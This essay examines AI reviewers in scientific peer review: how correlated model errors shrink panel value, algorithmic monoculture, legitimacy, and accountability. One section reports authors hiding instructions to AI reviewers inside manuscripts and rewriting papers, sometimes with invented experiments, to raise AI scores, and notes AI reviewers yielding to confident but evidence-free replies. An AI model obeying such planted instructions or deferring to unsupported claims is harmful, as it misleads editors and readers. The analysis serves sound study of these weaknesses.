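A single referee can misjudge a paper, so journals usually ask two or three. If one is too harsh and another too lenient, their mistakes partly cancel, and the average of their ratings comes closer to what the paper deserves. As in the jury theorem, this works only to the extent that the referees err independently. If AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, a group of them could be less accurate than a group of human referees, even if each AI reviewer is as good as a human referee.

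### How many opinions a panel is worth

Suppose that each referee's rating is typically off by 2 points on a ten-point scale. If their errors are independent, the average of n ratings is typically off by 2/√n points, which is about 1.2 for three referees and 0.2 for a hundred. Correlated errors shrink this benefit. If σ² is the average squared error of one rating and r is the correlation between any two referees' errors, the average of n ratings has a squared error of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, where independent referees would have σ²/n. The panel is therefore only as precise as a smaller panel of independent referees, whose size is

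n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This equals n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1, however many referees there are. For values of r in between, it approaches 1/r as the panel grows. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of two AI reviewers. If the reviewers' errors are correlated that strongly, three reviewers count as about 1.5 independent reviewers, ten count as 1.8, and no number counts as more than about 2. The typical error of 2 points falls to 1.6 with three reviewers and never gets below 1.4.

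Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits on how much information dependent sources of any kind can provide together, and found them "remarkably low". *RoPoLL* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.49 among 13 AI judges on two test sets, so all 13 together are worth about two independent judges.

However, the formula uses the correlation between reviewers' errors, and 0.49 is the correlation between their scores. Scores can also agree because the reviewers are right, as when two excellent referees both give a hopeless paper a low score. Separating shared insight from shared error would require knowing the paper's true quality, which nobody does.

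Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured errors directly on a task with an answer key. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more such models could not have raised this above 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, which they did on 319 items, they were wrong on 29, which would almost never happen with independent judges of the same accuracy.

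By the same calculation, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on Kohli's three test sets. This comparison favours people because the answer key was the majority vote of 100 human annotators, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct. The task is also much simpler than reviewing a paper, and the models are no longer the best available. Still, this is good evidence that models from competing companies can share a large part of their errors.

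### How alike AI reviews are

The main evidence on reviews themselves comes from an experiment by Baumann and colleagues, in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reviewed the same 60 randomly chosen papers from ICLR 2026. Software converted each review into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar content and wording. The researchers measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The average similarity between reviews of the same paper was 0.811 for human reviews and 8.7% higher, at 0.882, for AI reviews.

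That difference may look small because any two reviews of one paper describe the same work and so have a lot in common. When Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions, average similarity fell to 0.658 for human reviews but only to 0.835 for AI reviews, which is 27% higher.

They also compared reviews of different papers, where high similarity suggests generic criticism. The average similarity was 0.470 for human reviews, 0.553 for Claude's and 0.646 for GPT-5.1's. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in ICLR's own reviews appeared in less than 1%.

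Some of this similarity came from the experiment's design. Both models had the same prompt, which prescribed a fixed format, and the measure reflects wording as well as substance. The difference was much smaller in the real ICLR reviews, where referees presumably used various models and prompts. Reviews that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486 across papers, compared with 0.467 for the rest, though the difference appeared in all 21 of the conference's research areas.

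Kim and colleagues largely avoided the problem of wording by comparing individual criticisms of the *Nature*-family papers in their study. Two criticisms matched if both reviewers made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. An AI judge, which had agreed with human labels on 93% of a test sample, compared 65,704 pairs. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% of the pairs from two human referees and 5% of those from a human and an AI.

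The gap between 21% and 3% is partly due to the number of criticisms in each review. Two reviews with four criticisms each form 16 pairs, and only four of those (25%) would match even if the reviews were identical. With nine criticisms each, the maximum is 11%. The AI reviewers made about four criticisms each and the referees about nine, so the AI reviewers reached roughly four fifths of their maximum and the referees less than a third. The real difference is probably smaller than this, because one AI reviewer alone covered 27% of the referees' criticisms and three together covered nearly half. If the AI reviewers had nearly always repeated each other, the second and third would have added very little.

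Replacing one of three human referees with an AI leaves the panel nearly as diverse, because one AI reviewer covered about as many of a given referee's criticisms as another human did. Replacing all three reduces diversity more, because the AI reviewers overlap with each other much more than any of them does with a human.

### What the scores have in common

The scores in Baumann's experiment fit this pattern. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at 0.15 with human scores. An AI agreed with a human referee about as well as another human did, since two human referees' scores correlated at 0.14 on the same papers and at 0.18 across the whole conference.

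These correlations also allow a rough estimate of how much of the AI reviewers' agreement comes from recognising a paper's quality. Suppose that human referees agree only because each of them partly recognises that quality. AI reviewers agree with human referees about as much as the referees agree with each other, so AI scores would reflect quality about as well as human scores do. Recognising quality would then account for a correlation of about 0.16 between two AI reviewers. The remaining 0.33 must come from something that the models share with each other but not with the referees.

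This could be an insight that human referees lack. If it is all error, the AI reviewers' errors correlate at about 0.4, close to Kohli's figure. Three of them would then count as about 1.7 independent reviewers, and no panel of them, however large, would count as more than about 2.5. The estimate is rough because the correlation of 0.49 rests on 60 pairs of scores and human referees share prejudices too.

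Baumann and colleagues also found that AI scores predicted which papers ICLR accepted less well than human scores did, which they take as a sign that this uniformity has a practical downside. They measured this with AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On the 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, human scores reached 0.822 and AI scores 0.710.

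This comparison is weak evidence that the human referees judged the papers better. It is partly circular because human scores help determine which papers a conference accepts. The AI-generated reviews also counted toward those decisions, since referees had submitted them as their own, but ICLR had told area chairs about some of the reviews its detectors flagged, and the chairs may have given those less weight. Papers also tended to have more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is more reliable than a single score. On the 1,850 papers with at least two of each, the gap shrank to 0.798 against 0.751.

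### When every journal asks the same model

Authors usually submit a rejected paper elsewhere, which corrects many wrong rejections. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) notes that in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper rejected by one committee had roughly a 15% chance of being accepted by the other.

A good paper might have a three-in-four chance of acceptance at each of three venues. If the venues judge it independently, the chance that all three reject it is 1 in 64. If they all use the same model and always get the same verdict from it, resubmitting doesn't help, and the chance of three rejections is 1 in 4. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Baumann and colleagues point out that when many decision-makers rely on one model, their decisions can get worse overall even though each looks reasonable by itself.

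Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies peer review, worries that if a few models make subjective decisions about papers, their biases could shape which research journals accept and therefore which directions researchers pursue. One reader replied that human communities are monocultures too, and that AI reviewers might reveal where human prejudice leads a field to dismiss new questions. That is a good reason to add an AI to a human panel but a weaker reason to remove the humans, because without them the AI's own biases would be just as hard to notice.

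A model would not always give the same paper the same verdict. Hatzel and colleagues had four models score 984 submissions to an ACL review system three times with the same prompt. The three scores were not all the same in 40.5% of cases, and changing the prompt often made a larger difference. A rejected paper could therefore still be accepted elsewhere by luck. But another run of the same model adds no knowledge and would mostly miss the same things, whereas a different human referee may know something the first did not.

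Independent verdicts also help bad papers. If a paper has a 5% chance of acceptance at each venue, its chance of getting in somewhere rises to 23% after five attempts. Jessica Hullman notes that a noisier review system gives authors more reason to submit sloppy papers, because they might get lucky. If every journal used the same model, bad papers would lose many of these extra chances, but a good paper that the model misjudged would be rejected everywhere. Unorthodox papers would probably be at the greatest risk.

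### Papers written to please AI reviewers

If many journals use similar models, authors also have more to gain from learning what earns high scores from them. Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite their 60 papers to earn better AI reviews, without running any new experiments. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, AI reviewers scored the rewritten versions an average of 0.45 points higher than the originals on a scale from 1 to 10. The rating levels on that scale are two points apart, so a gain of this size would seldom get a clearly weak paper accepted, but it could change the decision for the many papers near the threshold. The rewritten abstracts and introductions were also 6.5% more similar to each other than the originals were.

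Baumann and colleagues attribute the gain to style, but their own checks suggest style is only part of the explanation. They compared both versions of five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained an experiment nobody had run, and another had a new theorem without a proof. Some papers may therefore have scored higher because of invented content. That would be worse than rewarding style, since catching false claims is one of the main purposes of review.

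In a stricter test on their 984 papers, Hatzel and colleagues had the same model edit and review. When they permitted only superficial edits, 36% of the papers scored higher and 22% scored lower. Much of this was chance, because when the model rescored the unedited papers, 27% rose and 28% fell. The edits themselves therefore raised the scores of perhaps one paper in ten. Instructions modelled on Baumann's, but without the parts that might invite substantial changes, had no significant effect. Restyling seems to raise scores with some models and instructions and do little with others.

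Some authors have tried the cruder method of hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this came to light in 2025 and cites later studies in which such instructions raised the scores that AI reviewers gave. ICML used the same weakness in its watermarks to catch referees who had broken its rules. Many conferences now reject papers that contain hidden instructions, and Shah says that simple versions are easy to detect. Restyling is harder to prohibit, since conferences allow authors to use AI to improve their writing and the result looks like ordinary editing.

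The same study by Wang and Liu's team tested two AI reviewers on ICLR 2025 submissions. The AI reviewers favoured prestigious institutions, marked down cautious writing and gave way to confident replies that contained no evidence. Although a journal can hide authors' institutions, it can hardly hide their tone. Giving way to confident replies is especially awkward for a journal that wants authors to be able to answer an AI's criticisms, because a confident author who is wrong might persuade the AI.

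### Varied models and private prompts

Journals could respond by using several different models, which helps if the models differ in their errors. In Kohli's test, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the least similar pair counted as about 1.7 independent judges and the most similar as 1.25. A journal would have to measure this correlation on its own papers, because knowing which companies made the models is a poor guide to how similar their errors are. Changing the prompt did not noticeably reduce the shared errors in the same test, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost to correlated errors.

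A private prompt like the one in King and Worthington's proposal offers only limited protection against gaming. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that score gains from rewording a paper for one AI reviewer can carry over to other models and prompts. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the system for bias, which is why Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish their prompts and model versions. A journal could partly achieve both protection and outside scrutiny by changing its prompt regularly and publishing the old ones.

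All of these experiments used models that newer ones have since overtaken. Better reviewing models might resist manipulation, but authors can use better models too. In Baumann's experiment, GPT-5.4 was better than GPT-5.1 at raising scores, whichever model was reviewing.

Defenders of AI review can also point out that authors have long gamed human referees, for instance through collusion rings, in which researchers secretly arrange to review each other's papers favourably. Baumann and colleagues answer that gaming one referee does not work on others, whereas a single way of rewriting papers can raise scores across several AI models. This is right about collusion, which requires the cooperation of particular people, but less convincing about style, since polished writing and confident claims probably impress many human referees as well. Authors can also test a draft on an AI reviewer as often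 as they like, which is a clearer difference from human review.

If every automated check can be gamed, as Hullman thinks, a field can only choose which incentives to tolerate. This is closer to the position of Baumann and colleagues than it first appears, because they demand only that authors cannot manipulate a system trivially. They and Shah want organisers to attack their own systems before using them. But nobody has said how large a gain from restyling would be acceptable. Human referees could provide a standard by scoring the original and rewritten versions of the same papers without knowing which was which, in the kind of study that Hatzel and colleagues recommend. If the human scores also rose by 0.45 points, the rewriting would have either improved the papers or fooled both kinds of reviewer, and the gain would no longer count against AI in particular.

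### What one human referee prevents

Some of these harms begin before AI replaces human referees. Authors have a reason to write for AI reviewers as soon as AI reviews carry any weight with editors. Secret use of AI also leaves editors with fewer independent opinions than they think they have, since three referees may all paste in reports from the same chatbot. In Baumann's figures for 14,174 ICLR 2026 papers, 57% had at least one review that Pangram labeled fully AI-generated, and 93 papers had only such reviews.

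Other harms arise only when no human referee remains. As long as one person judges the paper independently, that person may notice a mistake that all the models share. A paper restyled to please the models still has to convince that person. Resubmission also keeps much of its value, since a second journal would normally ask a different person. Once every referee is an AI, the editor may see three favourable reports and have no sign that anything is wrong. An editor who knows the field could still catch the mistake, but many editors handle papers outside their specialty and rely on referees for this reason.

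This protection takes fairly little human time. A journal that now uses two referees could replace one with an AI and halve the time people spend reviewing, while keeping nearly as much diversity as before. But the remaining referee has to form an opinion before reading the AI's report, as at AAAI-27, or the two may make the same mistake.

The human referee's opinion also needs enough weight. An editor who averages one human score with three AI scores gives the human a quarter of the weight. If all four reviewers are equally accurate and the AI reviewers' errors correlate at 0.4, the three AI reviewers are worth only 1.7 independent ones, and the human score should count for about 37%.

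## What makes peer review legitimate

One human referee on a panel can catch errors that the AI reviewers share. Even if better models no longer shared errors and nobody could game them, authors could still ask why they should accept a machine's verdict on their work, and readers could ask why they should trust a journal that relies on one. A review process has legitimacy in fact if authors, readers and the public accept it and its verdicts, and legitimacy by right if it deserves their acceptance.

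Legitimacy in fact and legitimacy by right can exist without each other. At ICLR 2026, 93 papers apparently received only AI-generated reviews. If one of these papers was rejected and its authors accepted the decision because they believed several experts had read it, the process had legitimacy in fact but hardly by right, because their acceptance rested on a mistake. Conversely, a journal may well deserve acceptance if it openly uses an AI referee, has tested it against specialists for years, publishes its errors and lets any author appeal to a human editor. But one physical scientist who answered the survey in IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) refuses to submit to or referee for any journal that allows LLMs anywhere in peer review. If enough researchers felt the same, this journal would have no legitimacy in fact and would soon receive no papers.

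### What researchers and the public accept

Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, collected 2,385 complete survey responses from people who had taken part in ICLR 2025. When asked whether conferences should provide AI reviews to supplement those of human experts, 56% said no. The respondents work on machine learning, so unfamiliarity with the technology is unlikely to explain their opposition. Opposition to replacing human reviews would presumably be higher.

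Among the physical scientists in IOP Publishing's survey, 57% would be unhappy if a referee used AI to write the report on their paper, and 42% if a referee used it to augment the report. Yet 32% had used AI tools in their own refereeing. Most of these 113 respondents had polished a finished review, and only six had uploaded a whole paper and asked for a report, which makes their use easier to reconcile with the objections. Opinion is also becoming more divided. The share who expected AI to have a neutral effect on peer review fell from 36% to 22% in a year, and most of the shift seems to have been toward optimism. Junior researchers were more positive than senior ones, so acceptance may grow.

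People who have received an AI review often like it but do not treat it as an authority. Leblanc and Picek (2026), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, gave authors at two small computer science venues a labelled ChatGPT review that did not affect the decision. Of the 56 authors who responded, 84% found it useful and 82% used some of it in the final version of their paper, but more than half trusted it less than the human reviews. About 77% thought venues should have to get authors' explicit consent before sending a paper to such a system. These views are consistent, since authors can check a suggestion and ignore it but must accept the decision on their paper.

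There seems to be no study of authors whose papers an AI actually rejected. One of Leblanc and Picek's respondents gives a hint of how they might react. Human referees had given the paper two accepts and a weak accept, while ChatGPT's ratings averaged a weak reject. The author complained that ChatGPT had "hugely amplified" limitations openly admitted in the paper. ChatGPT was harsh partly because the prompt asked for the standards of a top venue, although this was a regional workshop. If the AI had decided, the paper would have been rejected even though all three referees wanted to accept it.

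Evidence about the wider public is indirect. *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research* reports a representative survey of 1,465 people in the United Kingdom about AI in research, not in refereeing. While 77% supported public funding for research, only 42% did when the research involved generative AI, and between 34% and 40% would trust the science and the scientists less. Support dropped most among scientifically literate people, so better science education might not restore it. People may feel differently, however, about an AI that checks a scientist's work.

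All these surveys measure whether people accept a review process as legitimate. Whether the opponents are right depends on what would make a process deserve that acceptance. There are four plausible grounds: reliable results, a fair procedure, judges from the author's own community, and the consent of the people affected.

### Reliable results and the Riemann proof

If reliability were all that mattered, a journal should use whichever referees make the fewest mistakes. AI could meet this standard for catching errors, and may already do so in some fields. Neither humans nor AI can easily show that they meet it for judging importance. If Heesen and Bright are right about how poorly human review sorts papers, replacing human referees would sacrifice little legitimacy based on reliability.

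A recent proof shows what very high reliability looks like. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person reading one line per second without sleep would need more than six months to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day after several independent checks, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

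Mathematicians could accept the proof without trusting Claude because Lean's checker is an ordinary program that applies fixed logical rules and rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it. They did have to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, which people can do by reading the statement and its definitions. Anyone could run the check again. Mathematicians had also adopted Lean's standards long before this proof, and members of their community issued the certificate. The process was therefore reliable, followed a fair procedure and included the judgement of peers. It is still a weak precedent for AI refereeing because no AI's opinion decided whether the proof was correct.

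An empirical paper offers nothing comparable to check. Suppose one reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in a trial of 400 patients. Lean could confirm the theorem behind the statistical analysis, but not that nurses took the measurements properly, that the patients who dropped out resembled those who stayed, or that the patients existed. Better software would not close this gap, for a reason the philosopher Longino gives in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*. Data may consist of correlations, for example, while a hypothesis asserts a cause. No purely formal relation connects the two, so scientists need background assumptions to treat the data as evidence for the hypothesis. An AI referee can assess those assumptions, but no small, trusted program can confirm that its assessment is right.

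Even in mathematics, Lean can check only whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians had agreed for generations that the Riemann hypothesis was important. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, mention a large set of new results that OpenAI released in October 2026, many with Lean proofs. A journal that received these would know the Lean proofs were valid but would still have to decide which results deserved its readers' attention.

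### Reasons, equal treatment and a chance to reply

Authors may accept a verdict they think is wrong if the journal has treated them fairly. They can reasonably expect the journal to give reasons, apply the same standards to everyone and let them reply. Human review often fails to give reasons. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 desk-rejection letters, almost 60% of which contained only a stock phrase, such as that the paper did not meet the journal's criteria. An AI could give each of these authors a page of specific reasons at very little cost. The model may produce plausible reasons for a score it would have given anyway, but a human referee can do this too.

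Schintler and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Examination of the Ethics of AI-Mediated Peer Review*, argue that the legitimacy of AI review depends on whether it fits the ethos of science. The sociologist Merton (1942) gave the classic account of that ethos in *The Normative Structure of Science*, where he lists four norms. Universalism means judging claims by impersonal criteria, and what Merton calls "communism" means sharing findings as common property. Disinterestedness requires scientists not to put their own advantage ahead of the truth. Organised scepticism means suspending judgement and scrutinising beliefs by empirical and logical criteria.

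An AI can scrutinise a paper in this way, and universalism seems to support letting it. Merton holds that truth-claims must face the same criteria "whatever their source". A referee's objection is a truth-claim too, so authors cannot dismiss a correct one merely because an AI raised it. But universalism also protects authors from bias, and the AI reviewers that favoured prestigious institutions in earlier tests violated it, as prejudiced human referees do.

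The norm of disinterestedness is harder for an AI to satisfy. Merton saw no good evidence that scientists are unusually honest. He attributed the rarity of fraud to the scrutiny of fellow experts, to whom scientists must ultimately answer. An AI referee does not answer to anyone in this way, although the people who run it might.

Longino goes further than Merton in describing how a community should organise its scepticism. Criticism turns individual opinions into something more objective, but only under four conditions. They apply to a research community as a whole, and a journal that used only AI referees could help or hinder each of them:

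| Condition | What the community needs | What the journal could do |
|---|---|---|
| Public forums | Recognised places to criticise evidence, methods and reasoning | Publish the AI's reports and the authors' replies |
| Uptake of criticism | Beliefs that change over time in response to critics | Change the prompt or model when authors show that it is wrong |
| Public standards | Shared criteria that make a criticism relevant | Publish the criteria and test whether the model follows them |
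| Equality of intellectual authority | A consensus that comes from dialogue among all relevant perspectives, not from power | Use models and people with different outlooks |

Of Longino's conditions, equality of intellectual authority is the hardest for AI refereeing to meet. Longino wants to prevent any set of assumptions from dominating just because it is common or unnoticed. The shared assumptions of a few similar models could dominate in this way, whereas an AI on a mostly human panel would add a perspective. A field whose journals used only AI referees might still meet the condition if people kept criticising papers after publication, but papers would need much more public criticism than most now get.

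Longino's standards also affect which criticisms authors have to answer. A community has to address only criticisms that bear on its goals, which would excuse authors from replying to much of an AI's nitpicking. However, *What counts as relevant criticism?* (2024) points to a tension, because Longino also wants the goals themselves to be open to criticism. One criticism from GPT-5.2 was that particle physicists had not published enough detail about their analysis. The expert called this irrelevant by the field's norms, but it could also be a fair challenge to those norms. A journal could publish such a criticism for others to discuss without requiring one paper's authors to defend their whole field.

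### Whether an AI can be a peer

Academics also expect judgement by members of their own community, somewhat as defendants expect a jury of citizens. Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath, writing in Times Higher Education, argues that AI cannot provide it:

1. A peer shares the field's live disputes and understands a paper's place in them.
2. A peer has a stake in whether the finding is true.
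3. Authors can persuade a peer.
4. None of this holds for an AI, so an AI cannot do peer review.

Not every referee needs to share the field's disputes. A medical journal may send a trial to a statistician who has never treated the disease and does not know which theories about it are controversial, and nobody considers the report illegitimate. Longino even allows evaluation by "anyone, not just by members of the community" who share all its standards. But the statistician usually reports alongside specialists. An editor who asked three statisticians and no cardiologist about a heart drug would learn little about what the trial adds to the field. Bhardwaj's premise is therefore plausible for a panel as a whole, but not for each member.

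Anonymous referees are a problem for the premise about having a stake. Bhardwaj writes that AI systems "cannot be embarrassed to be wrong", but normally only the editor and perhaps the other referees know whom to blame for an anonymous referee's mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) discusses the philosopher David Hull's argument that scientists are honest because they fear for their reputations, and notes that this works only if others are likely to detect cheating. Authors accept anonymous review even though they cannot trace a report to its writer, so something besides a public reputation must motivate these referees. In Rao and colleagues' survey, 48% of respondents felt a stronger incentive to write a good review when the conference might publish it, even without their name.

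A stake can also make a referee worse. A referee whose own theory predicts the opposite result cares a great deal about the paper, and Bhardwaj accepts that ego and personal gain can bias judgement. Authors need some assurance that the referee is trying to get the answer right. That assurance may come from a person's professional pride or curiosity, but for an AI it would have to come from how its developers trained it and how the journal tested it. The journal would therefore have to produce evidence that it now seldom produces for its human referees.

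Models do change their verdicts when authors reply, but that alone does not refute the premise about persuasion. Sahu and colleagues found that their AI reviewers performed worse after reading the replies, possibly because they deferred to the authors too much. A referee who gives way to any confident answer has not been persuaded in the sense that matters to Bhardwaj. A journal could test for this by answering the same false objection once with the evidence that refutes it and once with confident phrases alone. A good referee would withdraw the objection only when given the evidence.

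Many human referees might fail the test too, probably for the opposite reason. At ICLR 2025, 69% of ratings did not change after the authors replied, and some of the referees who kept their ratings must have ignored good answers. If a future model passed, Bhardwaj could still ask whether authors would work as hard to persuade a machine, and whether papers would improve less if they did not. Leblanc and Picek's results are mildly reassuring, since most of their respondents used suggestions from an AI review even though they did not have to satisfy it.

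Some respondents to IOP Publishing's survey argue more simply that peer review is by definition done by peers, and AI is not one. A journal could avoid this objection by calling the process something else. Who counts as a peer has also changed over time. Merton recounts that when the Royal Society wanted to exclude John Graunt, a tradesman who pioneered the study of population statistics, Charles II told it to admit any more such tradesmen it could find. Heidari and Mohseni accept that communities decide who their members are and could one day admit AI systems. They think membership would be hard to refuse if the systems could take part in the practices by which scientists answer for their claims, but at present a community cannot sanction an AI as it can a member.

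Bhardwaj's argument therefore doesn't rule out AI referees, but it gives a good reason to keep a member of the field who knows its disputes on the panel. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) asks whether journals would need any more reviewers if a machine handled verification and one human expert judged significance and fairness. That arrangement would satisfy Bhardwaj's main concern, that only a peer can say whether a paper belongs in the field's shared conversation. It is less clear whether one expert can speak for a whole field, since experts in the same field often disagree.

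### Whether other people can understand the result

Heidari and Mohseni defend human referees without relying on any weakness in AI. They assume that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, and argue as follows:

1. One indispensable aim of science is for humans to understand the world together, to pass this understanding on, and to use it for their own ends.
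2. Peer review tests whether other humans can understand a paper and whether it matters to them.
3. An AI review cannot show either of these things, however accurate it is.
4. A human referee should therefore evaluate the central argument and answer for the recommendation, while AI checks such things as statistics, code and references.

They call a finding verified when methods that the community accepts have confirmed it, and understood when people can also explain, defend and contest it. A Lean proof that nobody can explain is only verified. Mathematicians faced this problem in the 1970s, when Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Their colleagues debated whether this was a proof or only showed that the theorem was true, and came to accept it partly because humans had designed its strategy. The Riemann proof may become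 easier to understand in time. A version of 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November, is at least short enough for people to study. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein, who had no part in the proof, confirmed both versions by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

One objection is that scientists already rely on results they do not understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Hardwig's example of large physics experiments, in which no single participant fully understands the evidence. Heidari and Mohseni reply that this understanding is still spread among people whom others can question, whereas AI can take over a task and leave nobody who understands it. This is a good answer for results that no human grasps, but it is less convincing for an ordinary paper whose human authors can explain every step, because an AI referee would not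 remove their understanding.

The premise about what peer review tests is also open to doubt. Two or three referees are a small sample of a field, and a referee who cannot follow a paper may have the wrong specialism. Researchers also find out whether they understand a paper when they teach it, present it to colleagues or try to build on it. The argument shows that people must read important papers closely at some point, but Heesen and Bright would have them do so after publication. The argument is much stronger for papers that an AI has largely written. A referee may then be the first person to work through the paper's reasoning, and a journal that skipped this step could publish many results that no human had understood.

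Heidari and Mohseni compare a scientific community's judgment of importance to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. By the same reasoning, an AI that perfectly predicted which papers a community would find important would still lack the community's authority to choose them.

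The comparison with elections fits peer review only loosely, since a field does not vote on a submission. An editor or a matching program picks a few referees, and a different few might well have decided differently. Heidari and Mohseni, who were writing about decisions on which questions science should pursue, also allow people to delegate routine choices as long as humans set the standards and keep real authority to overrule the AI. One verdict among 40,000 at a conference is closer to a routine choice. The election argument therefore strongly supports the community's claim to decide what its venues should look for, but gives weaker support to its claim to have a human judge each paper.

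Their position also has a drawback, which they acknowledge. Because human review is scarce and AI can produce papers cheaply, they would limit how many papers each author may submit. They would also let people use a verified result before anyone understands it, such as an AI-discovered drug that works in clinical trials, provided it is labeled as not yet understood. Journals could similarly label papers that only AI has refereed, so readers would know that no independent person had yet worked through the argument.

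### What authors can consent to

Consent can justify treatment that would otherwise be unfair, provided people know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. The Agents4Science conference came close to meeting these conditions. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes how three AI models scored every submission, human experts reviewed 79 of the papers without seeing the AI reviews, and the organisers made the decisions. The conference existed to try out AI authors and reviewers, and anyone who disliked the idea could submit elsewhere. A doctoral student who needs a paper at ICLR to get a job has much less choice, so ticking a box on the submission form would be weak evidence that they consented to AI review.

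Boos proposes a more radical use of consent for a health sciences journal. Three AI models, running on the journal's own computers, would score each anonymised manuscript from 1 to 5 on its methods, statistics, clarity and citations. By default, they could pass it to human referees or return it for revision, but could not issue a final rejection. Authors could instead authorise the models in advance to reject the paper. Then, if two of the three scored it below 3.5 on the same criterion, the journal would return it with the reasons, without any editor or referee seeing it.

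Boos argues that rejection hurts partly because other people witness it. An author may feel that the editor and referees associate them with failure, and a rejection that no human sees would avoid this. Boos presents this benefit as a hypothesis to test, since there is no direct evidence for it and nobody has yet tried the system on real manuscripts.

Authors would need to understand the rejection rule before agreeing, because it is stricter than it sounds. Suppose all three models give a paper 5 for methods, statistics and citations, but two give it 3 for clarity and the other gives it 5. The average is about 4.7. The default policy would send this paper to human referees, but the optional one would reject it because two models scored the same criterion below 3.5. The thresholds are provisional, but an author who chose privacy on these terms would also be accepting a stricter standard.

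If the authors know this, their consent answers most complaints they could make on their own behalf. They chose to risk a mistaken rejection in return for privacy, and Boos would let them choose differently for any future submission. In that case, the AI's rejection harms them little more than harsh private feedback would. The harm would be much greater if many journals adopted the same models and offered quicker decisions to authors who opted in. Researchers with a deadline might feel they had to agree, and every journal using the models could reject a paper they misjudged.

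Authors cannot consent for everyone else, however. Patients lose out if the models reject a sound study of their disease, and so do researchers in a small field whose methods the models do not recognise. Boos acknowledges that an AI could silently reject legitimate work and that consent does not fully solve this, and proposes logging every rejection and looking for patterns of bias. Logs could reveal that papers on one subject get unusually low scores, but someone would have to read a sample of those papers to find out whether they deserved the scores. Authors could give separate permission for this reading, perhaps after a delay and with their names removed.

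Consent is an even weaker justification for letting an AI accept papers. An author who agrees to an AI rejection bears most of the risk, whereas a wrong acceptance mainly harms readers, who did not agree to it. A doctor who relies on a published trial needs to know that the review process was reliable, which the author's consent cannot show. Boos's plan accounts for this difference by requiring every published paper to pass three human referees, who would not see the AI's scores, and a human editor.

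## The argument that a human must answer for the decision

If a published trial turns out to be wrong, doctors and patients can hold a human editor like the one in Boos's plan accountable. This suggests an argument against AI refereeing that would apply even if AI made fewer mistakes than people.

Accountability has three parts: explaining a decision, correcting it and bearing consequences for it. Suppose a journal rejects the study of air pollution in China because its reviewer, like Claude Opus 4.5, overlooks the authors' correction for a known bias in climate models. The authors may want to know why the reviewer thought the correction was missing and whether the decision depended on that objection. They may also want someone with the authority to drop the objection and reopen the decision. Someone may also have to bear consequences, such as losing a place on the journal's list of referees.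 A journal can provide one part without the others. It can explain its decisions in detail but hear no appeals, or drop a careless referee but let the rejection stand without looking at the paper again.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Decisions that shape careers and public knowledge need someone who can answer for them.
2. An AI system cannot answer for a decision.
3. Nobody can answer for a judgement they are unable to assess.
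4. Therefore a human who has assessed the paper must decide.

### Referees whom authors cannot identify

The first premise seems to require something that human review doesn't provide. Most authors never learn who their referees were, so they cannot confront them or damage their reputations. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* adds that hardly anyone checks or corrects the reviews, and that a careless one can easily go unnoticed at a large conference run mostly by volunteers.

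Defenders can reply that referees answer to the editor, who knows their names. An editor can ask what an objection means, disregard it, and stop inviting someone who writes bad reports. Conference organisers sometimes use similar power, as when ICML removed 51 reviewers in 2026. The editor answers to authors and to the society or publisher that owns the journal. The premise requires only that somebody in this chain can answer for the decision, so it is compatible with anonymous referees.

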